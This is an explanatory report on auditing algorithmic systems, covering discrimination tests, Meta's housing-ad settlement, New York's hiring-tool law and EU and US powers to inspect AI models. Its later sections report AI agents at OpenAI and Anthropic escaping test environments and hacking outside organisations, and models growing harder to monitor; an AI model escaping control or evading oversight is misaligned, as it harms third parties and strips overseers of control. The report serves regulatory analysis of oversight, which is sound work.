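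Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, worked out when the two comparisons together can be trusted. They assumed that one group's share of the people at each risk level only rises or only falls as risk increases. Under that assumption, they proved that officers must be using a lower threshold for a group with both a higher search rate and a lower success rate. The assumption fails when officers can distinguish the guilty from the innocent much more easily in one group, as in the example with 71% and 64%. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops. They applied the test to 2.8 million stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

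Auditors can use the same test on software. DWP's model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and the older group's referrals were less often correct. Both differences suggest that the model referred older people at a lower level of actual risk. The model also referred claimants aged 16 to 24 more often than those aged 35 to 44, but the younger group's referrals were more often correct. These two results suggest opposite conclusions, so the test is inconclusive for this group. Even the result for older claimants depends on DWP employees having judged both age groups' referrals equally well.

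### When staff overrule the score

Many systems only advise a person, and the records may show what that person decided but not how much the advice mattered. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every hearing and randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw it.

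The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points, and the share of people who got cash bail was about 25% in both groups. An auditor with records only from the cases where the judge saw the recommendation might wrongly conclude that the tool was driving most decisions.

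The trial also partly avoided the selective labels problem. Judges make two kinds of error, releasing people who go on to misbehave and imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved. The court's records show the first kind directly. The number of errors of the second kind is the number of people who would have behaved if released, minus the number the judge released who did behave. Nobody knows the first of these numbers, but random assignment makes it about the same share of both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

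These results come from one county and one tool, but they fit the wider evidence, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise as showing at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

Outsiders can rarely run such a trial, but they can sometimes compare people just above and just below a cut-off. A defendant with a COMPAS score of 5 is probably much like one with a score of 4, but only the 5 is labelled medium risk. If judges treat the two very differently, the label is a likely cause. Barenstein cites a 2018 study by Bo Cowgill that made this comparison with ProPublica's data and found a noticeable effect. However, Barenstein was unsure whether Cowgill had corrected the error in the file.

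### Harm without an explanation

An auditor can establish who bore a system's mistakes without knowing what caused them. In ProPublica's data, among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 45% of Black defendants (805 people) and 23% of white defendants (349 people). Those percentages would be the same whether the formula relied on age, criminal history or some other factor. Chouldechova found that the gap persisted among defendants with few prior offences, which means that long criminal records cannot fully explain it.

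Chouldechova shows how to convert a gap in false positive rates into a difference in punishment. Suppose every flagged defendant spends 30 more days in jail than an unflagged one. Because the false positive rate is 21.4 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, the average Black defendant who does not reoffend then spends about 6.4 more days in jail (0.214 × 30) than the average white defendant who does not reoffend. If judges ignored half of the flags at random, the difference would be 3.2 days. An auditor can make this calculation without knowing how COMPAS calculates its scores, but needs to know what judges do with them.

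Sometimes the file records the harm itself, such as a stopped benefit or a refused loan. The auditor can then compare how often each group suffered it without having to separate the software's influence from the staff's. This comparison doesn't show whether the harm was a mistake. For loans, the auditor may be unable to tell, because nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem). A wrongly stopped benefit is easier to identify, because an investigator can check whether the person was entitled to it.

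Finding a remedy usually takes more than outcome data. If a welfare agency wrongly investigates too many migrants, the cause might be an input to the model, the cut-off or the way staff treat flagged cases, any of which could produce the same table of errors. The reporters in Rotterdam could isolate the effect of a single input because they had the model itself.

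## Regulators that order companies to measure their own systems

Outside auditors often lack data they need, such as people's race or what happened to the applicants a system turned away. The company may be able to supply it. Unlike advertisers and researchers, Meta can work out which Facebook users could have seen an advertisement but didn't. In one form of compelled evaluation, the company runs the measurement itself, but a regulator or court has a say in which metric and data it uses, who checks the results and what the public sees.

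### The case against Meta

In 2018 the US housing department accused Facebook of violating the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination on grounds including race, sex, religion and disability. The complaint covered both the options advertisers used to choose an audience and the software that delivered the ads. Studies with paired ads later found that the delivery software skewed who saw an ad. The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, on June 21, 2022, and filed an agreed settlement the same day.

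In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but promised to build a system that would deliver housing ads more evenly by sex and estimated race. It also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*.

The two sides signed the settlement before deciding how well the system had to work. If they did not agree on targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would become void and the government could go back to suing. They reached a final agreement in January 2023, after a short extension.

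### The gap Meta had to reduce

The settlement compares two groups of users. An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw the housing ad. The settlement calls the difference between them the variance, although it is not the variance used in statistics:

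V = ½ Σ |e − d|

The sum is over the demographic groups. For each group, e is its share of all the ad impressions (single showings of an ad) that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days, and d is its share of this ad's impressions. If women received 50% of the eligible audience's impressions but 60% of this ad's, V is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men to close the gap.

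The baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads, so an ad can have zero variance without reaching equal numbers of men and women. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier ad delivery. Under the settlement, a group that Meta had shown fewer ads in the past month would get less weight in the baseline.

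### The Variance Reduction System

Meta runs an auction each time it has a chance to show someone an ad. As Imana and colleagues explain, the winner is the ad with the highest total value:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta's software usually sets the bid for the advertiser.

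After a housing ad has started running, the Variance Reduction System (VRS) periodically measures the ad's variance. A machine-learning model then uses the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the potential viewer to raise or lower the bid, with the aim of bringing the ad's audience closer to the baseline. The model does not receive the viewer's sex or race. Advertisers don't learn how the system changed their bids or what that cost them.

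### Targets and reported results

The targets set a minimum for coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold of either 5% or 10%. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose in April, August and December 2023. Separate, slightly lower targets applied to all housing ads with at least 300 impressions.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's results every four months. The table shows the first and last sets of targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the coverage Meta reported for January to April 2023 and May to August 2024.

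| Trait and threshold | April 2023 target | Reported, early 2023 | December 2023 target | Reported, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse verified compliance in all five reports it issued from June 2023 to October 2024, though some margins were narrow. In the first period under the final targets, it reported 81.3% coverage for race at the 10% threshold among ads with at least 300 impressions. The target was 80.1%.

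The company could meet the final targets even if almost a fifth of its larger housing ads exceeded a 10% variance by race.

### Estimating race

Meta used the sex that users gave in their profiles and excluded impressions from users whose sex it did not know. It had no record of users' race, so it estimated race from surname and postal area using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain area. BISG would give someone with that surname who lives there a 75% chance of being Black. Meta assigned a person to a racial group if the probability was above 50%. A higher cut-off would misclassify fewer people but leave more unclassified.

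Errors in estimating race can hide a disparity. Suppose an ad's audience is 65% Black and 35% white, the baseline is 50% each, and the method misclassifies 20% of each group as the other. The audience would appear to be 59% Black (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2), while the baseline would still appear even. The true variance is 15%, but Meta would measure 9% and count the ad as within the 10% threshold. These error rates are invented, but Imana and colleagues cite evidence that ignoring such errors can understate real disparities in ad delivery.

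### What privacy protection did to the numbers

Meta also added random noise to its counts of impressions by race, using differential privacy, a technique that makes it hard to learn anything about one person from published totals. Guidehouse could not get Meta's individual-level data, so it used data on artificial users and ads to test the effect of the noise. Meta processed this data 30 times with noise, and Guidehouse processed it without noise.

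In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the noise raised average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%. One ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs, although the impressions were identical each time. Variance cannot be negative, so noise in either direction usually makes a nearly balanced ad look less balanced, and in this test it made Meta's performance look worse. Coverage fell so much partly because about 31% of the artificial ads were within a percentage point of the 5% threshold.

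Noise can also help a company pass, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) describes two ways. If many ads are just above a threshold, noise will push some below it. Because Meta replaced negative counts with zero, noise could also reduce the measured variance of ads with few impressions. In a new artificial dataset, noise raised coverage at the 5% threshold by 0.58 percentage points. Meta had beaten the corresponding target by 7.2 points, so a 0.58-point effect would not have changed the result.

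Imana and colleagues complain that Meta did not disclose the strength of the noise in its documentation or to the reviewer. Guidehouse's 2024 report says that the targets agreement defines the settings, which suggests that the reviewer, unlike researchers relying on Meta's documentation, could find them.

### What the reviewer could check

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says that Guidehouse would "investigate and verify" compliance. Guidehouse's main check was narrower, because it recalculated the variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. The results matched Meta's figures in every row, which is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but little evidence that the totals were right.

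The tests on artificial data went further, because they could reveal errors in how Meta sampled users, estimated race or added up impressions, but they could not show that Meta had recorded real impressions accurately. No one could recount an eligible audience later either, because Meta sampled up to about 6,000 users and did not store the rest.

Guidehouse was also rather lenient about small samples. It set the minimum at 385 users because that gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but this margin is as large as the stricter variance threshold. A sample of 6,000 would be much more suitable, with a margin of about 1.3 points. Guidehouse did calculate that the cases with 385 users or fewer could not have changed the overall result.

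Imana and colleagues tested the system independently, using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as hair products, golf and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch on VRS. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them VRS ads had a variance below 5%. Variance by sex was lower even without VRS, at below 5% in 15 of the other 18 pairs.

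This test is partly circular. The researchers didn't know Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that used VRS, which tends to make those ads look close to the baseline. However, the estimate was close to the makeup of the accounts that Meta had matched to the researchers' audience lists, so the result is probably sound.

VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both demographic groups saw less of it. The researchers then ran a separate campaign for each group, splitting the budget equally. These campaigns reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money, so an ad can reach a fairer audience without reaching fewer people.

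### Gaps in the metric

A company can meet a precise target without achieving what the regulator wanted. The settlement counts impressions, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance if the baseline were half men and half women.

Coverage also gives every ad equal weight. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race even if the ads with most of the impressions missed the threshold. There is no evidence that it did this. The reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed, and regulators could prevent it by setting separate targets for large and small ads.

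The targets cover only sex and race, although the Fair Housing Act also protects other traits, such as disability and national origin. They do not cover combinations of traits, so an ad that Black women rarely saw could meet both targets.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use this software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

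The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The following numbers are invented:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
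| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 33 | 33% | 0.66 |

The tool selects 41% of all women and 48.3% of all men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.85. For Black applicants it is 0.82 (39% divided by 47.5%). US employment regulators traditionally suspect discrimination when a ratio is below 0.8. Both of these ratios are above that level, but the ratio for Black women is well below it. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report results for combinations of race and sex, which the Meta settlement does not. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

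The ratio doesn't account for qualifications, and it may not describe the employer that publishes it. Under city rules, several employers can rely on one audit of their pooled data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' data.

The law's biggest weakness is its scope. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to publish or explain that decision.

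*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used a covered tool. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the tools treated groups roughly equally, or that employers with worse results decided that the law did not cover them.

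The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) called the city's enforcement ineffective in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. Among the same 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. At the start of 2026, the law was in force, but there was little sign that employers who ignored it would be caught.

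### Why the Meta results were easier to check

Both schemes have a fixed metric, so a metric alone is not enough. They differ most clearly in who decides what the rules cover. The Meta settlement defines a housing ad and requires Meta to look for such ads before publishing them and to report how many it misclassified in its samples. A New York employer decides for itself whether the rules apply.

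Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, which have no binding target. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by showing the hair product ad to three audiences. Black users received 60% to 65% of impressions without VRS, 55% to 60% when the ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% when it was labelled as housing. This is a small test of one ad, but it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker.

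Companies paid the outside reviewers in both schemes. Meta proposed Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent and could have suggested someone else. If Meta had refused to give Guidehouse information, the dispute could have gone to a judge. A New York employer can choose its auditor without the city's approval, and the city doesn't routinely recalculate the results.

A better order would let the reviewer choose some of the tests. In their 2022 paper, Imana and colleagues propose that an auditor submit a trial ad and a list of people whose demographic traits are known. The platform would return noisy versions of its scores for how relevant the ad is to those people, without revealing its code. For the fairness measure they studied, the noise would typically require about four times as many people, a modest increase for a check that doesn't rely on the company's own totals.

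New York can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counting as a separate violation. Those fines could add up, but only if someone investigates. If Meta missed a target under the settlement, it had to explain and correct the failure but faced no automatic fine. A continuing dispute could reach a judge with the power to impose other remedies. That threat was more serious than the $115,054 penalty, which was trivial for a company of Meta's size.

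The threat also lasted only until the settlement's term ended on June 27, 2026. The settlement did not require Meta to keep using VRS or publishing results after that.

### Logs obtained through a lawsuit

Even when no regulator is involved, a court can also order a company to hand over data. In discovery, a stage of US civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Judges settle disputes over what is relevant and whether producing it would be too burdensome.

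A copyright case against OpenAI shows how this can work for an AI model. The New York Times and the other publishers that sued wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025, Wang instead ordered the company to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because conversations without any copied text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

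The full sample is also much better evidence. A keyword search chosen by OpenAI could miss close paraphrases, and the publishers would have no way to estimate how many. With the whole sample, their experts can try different definitions of copying and count the results. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a copied passage, the sample would be expected to contain about 200 cases, though sampling error means the actual number would usually fall between about 170 and 230.

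However, discovery is a poor substitute for routine audits. It requires a plaintiff with a viable legal claim and enough money to pursue it. Confidentiality orders usually limit who can see sensitive material, so other researchers may be unable to check the experts' analysis. Logs that a company deleted before it had a duty to preserve them may be impossible to recover.

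## Regulators' powers to inspect a model, and whether they reach internal models

Guidehouse mostly checked totals that Meta had supplied. The European Commission can run its own tests on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because the EU's AI Act lets it order developers to give it access. US law has no direct equivalent. Lawyers disagree about whether the European power covers a model its developer has never released.

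### The EU procedure

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers. The Commission's enforcement powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

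An investigation usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and a company that still doesn't answer risks a fine for that alone.

Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could help the office work out which tests the developer has already run and what access the office would need to check them.

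The Commission can request access to a model under Article 92. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, gives two grounds for an evaluation. One is to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The other is to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models. On that ground, the AI Office could in principle evaluate a model without first requesting information.

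The second ground applies particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue one. Before requesting access on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

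The AI Office can run the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine the developer or require it to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU market, or withdraw it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

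### What access can include

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let software send queries to a model, and through other suitable technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, specifies that access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. It may also include every level of access that the developer's employees have.

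The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand full access every time. An API may be enough to test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. An evaluator who wants to look for hidden abilities by retraining the model slightly needs the weights or nearly equivalent access.

Employee-level access is especially important for evaluating models used in-house. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. An evaluator who received only the version sold to customers could miss the risks created by this training and these abilities.

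The access decision can also set minimum speeds and volumes. If an evaluation needs 100,000 queries and the developer allows one per minute, the tests would take more than 69 days. The regulation forbids technical or other limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the company could read the test questions and adjust the model to pass. But without logs, the company would find it harder to dispute a result or notice misuse of the evaluators' account. The regulation partly addresses the risk of misuse by requiring outside experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

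When it chooses experts, the Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff they share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the appointment of an embedded evaluator who already works with a developer, though it doesn't prohibit it. The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. A developer can object to an expert's independence or qualifications, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

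Under the regulation, before it can fine a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or access, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

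The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. In an urgent case, it can also keep a model off the market before then if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. They were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

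Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about their compliance with copyright rules.

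A second set of requests concerned incidents during the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to a July report carried by Euronext. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. News of the requests was out by October 9, when dpa-AFX published *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

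Whatever its view of the voluntary documents, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

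The Commission does not appear to have made an Article 92 access decision against either company, and no such decision against any other developer is publicly known. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. This would bring the companies closer to a fine but would not in itself give the AI Office access to a model.

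ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has nonetheless tested a model in restricted deployment. In September, it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández notes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, so the evaluation was not compelled.

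Staffing may limit how often the Commission can use its power. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Outside experts could help, but only if they are independent enough to qualify. An open letter summarised by Uuk urges EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want the EU to get better at verifying developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations.

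### Does the Act cover a model that was never released?

The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This position is easiest to defend for a model that the developer eventually sells, because the duties can then cover all of its development. It is less clear what would bring a model under the Act if the developer never sells it.

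The difficulty comes from how legislators wrote the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher who spoke to Soares, describes it as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. The Act complicates this by separating systems, which are usable products such as chatbots or coding agents, from the models inside them. According to Kwon and Casper, the article on the Act's scope refers to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market.

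Kwon and Casper argue that the Act can still reach most models in operational use inside a company. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". They say that a company that uses a model for real work normally builds it into a system by connecting it to tools and internal data. According to Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, a developer who puts such a system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.

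One exemption covers research, testing and development before a company releases a system or puts it into service. Another covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think neither should protect a model that helps develop commercial products, since the company is already using it for ordinary business.

That argument is plausible but not secure. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own. Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could rely on this exception for a model that only drafts internal reports, but would have a weaker case if the model wrote much of the code for the developer's next commercial release.

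The "own use" route applies to systems put into service in the EU. It would probably not cover a model that an American developer let only its staff in California use, but giving the same model to staff in Dublin might bring it under the Act.

The summer's incidents raise a different question: whether the Act covers agents that are still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on October 14, made the disagreement over this public, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays its main arguments. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service.

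An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this argument, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't resolve the legal problem. Companies normally place a product on the market deliberately, and a developer whose agent escaped can say it never chose to release anything. The Commission might do better to focus on the developer's conduct before the escape. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That approach would avoid describing an escape as a product launch,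 but it would work only if the Act's duties apply during research.

The strength of the Commission's position therefore depends on how the developer uses the model:

| Situation | Best argument that the Act applies | Best argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold only to chosen customers, some in the EU | The developer has placed the model on the EU market | Little, since a sale need not be open to everyone |
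| Used only by the developer's staff, some in the EU | Own use counts as putting a system into service | Recital 97 has an exception for purely internal processes |
| Used only by staff outside the EU | The Commission says that duties start with training | Nobody has sold or used the model in the EU |
| Still in testing, but escapes and affects the EU | The effects reach the EU market | The Act exempts testing, and nobody released the model |

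Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. Gori sees no clear consensus on whether those powers cover models still in testing. A court may have to decide, and it could do so if a company refused an access request.

### Finding out what to inspect

Even if the Act covers internal models, the AI Office has to know that a particular model exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish jurisdiction, but may have to establish jurisdiction before they can demand that information.

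The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet the Act's duties, fills part of this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code requires developers to report in detail on a model's capabilities and test results when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for an internal-only model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. Signatories must also report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, including before release.

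Those reports help only if companies file them. Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission's claim suggests that it considers incidents during testing reportable, even if its power to punish companies for them is limited.

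The Commission's strongest sanctions are also less effective against internal models. Withdrawing a model from the EU market has no effect if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut down the model and was using another. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem. Fines would still matter because they are based on the company's total turnover, not on sales of the model.

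### State laws in the United States

California and New York address internal use more explicitly than the EU does, but they require developers to provide information, not access to their models. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries of these assessments.

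The table compares the California and New York laws with Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law is broadly similar, so its column gives only its start date and main addition, outside audits. The details for California and New York come mostly from Kwon and Casper, and the dates for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois audit rule comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

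| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Internal use | Published framework covers its risks; confidential summary every quarter | Same as California | – |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | – |
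| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, starting in 2028 |

The California and New York laws both require a developer to review its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively" in-house. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. A developer can therefore argue that a model is still experimental while employees use it for more and more of their work.

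Quarterly summaries can also miss changes between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March the system might be much more capable, but the company decides whether any single change is large enough to require a new disclosure. The next summary gives the state the company's description without the test results behind it, and neither law provides an independent way to check that description.

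New York requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so regulators there will know which companies to question, but not which models those companies are running. California has no register, but it protects employees working on critical safety risks who report concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the New York law. For internal-only models, a whistleblower may be the only person outside management who can tell a regulator that a company's summary is wrong.

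New York's penalties are small compared with the EU's. The Paypers reports that the state's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

Illinois comes closest to addressing the lack of verification, since its law is, according to Morrison Foerster, the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check a company's claims about internal use against its records. But unlike the EU's power, a required audit doesn't necessarily let the state run its own tests on the model.

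### Federal powers and voluntary agreements

The US federal government relies on a mixture of legal powers and voluntary agreements. None of the four main arrangements is a general power to inspect a frontier model:

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | What it provides | Reach over internal-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release framework | No | Government access before a model's release | Little, if no release is planned |
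| Export controls | Yes | Power to stop foreign nationals from using a model | Can cover the developer's own foreign staff |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands | Yes | Documents for an investigation | Possible if relevant to the investigation |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors hired by the companies | Depends on what the auditors examine |

The pre-release framework, created by an executive order in June 2026, invites developers to give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether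 a developer has left a model out. The EU's powers, by contrast, have a published legal basis, though their limits are unclear.

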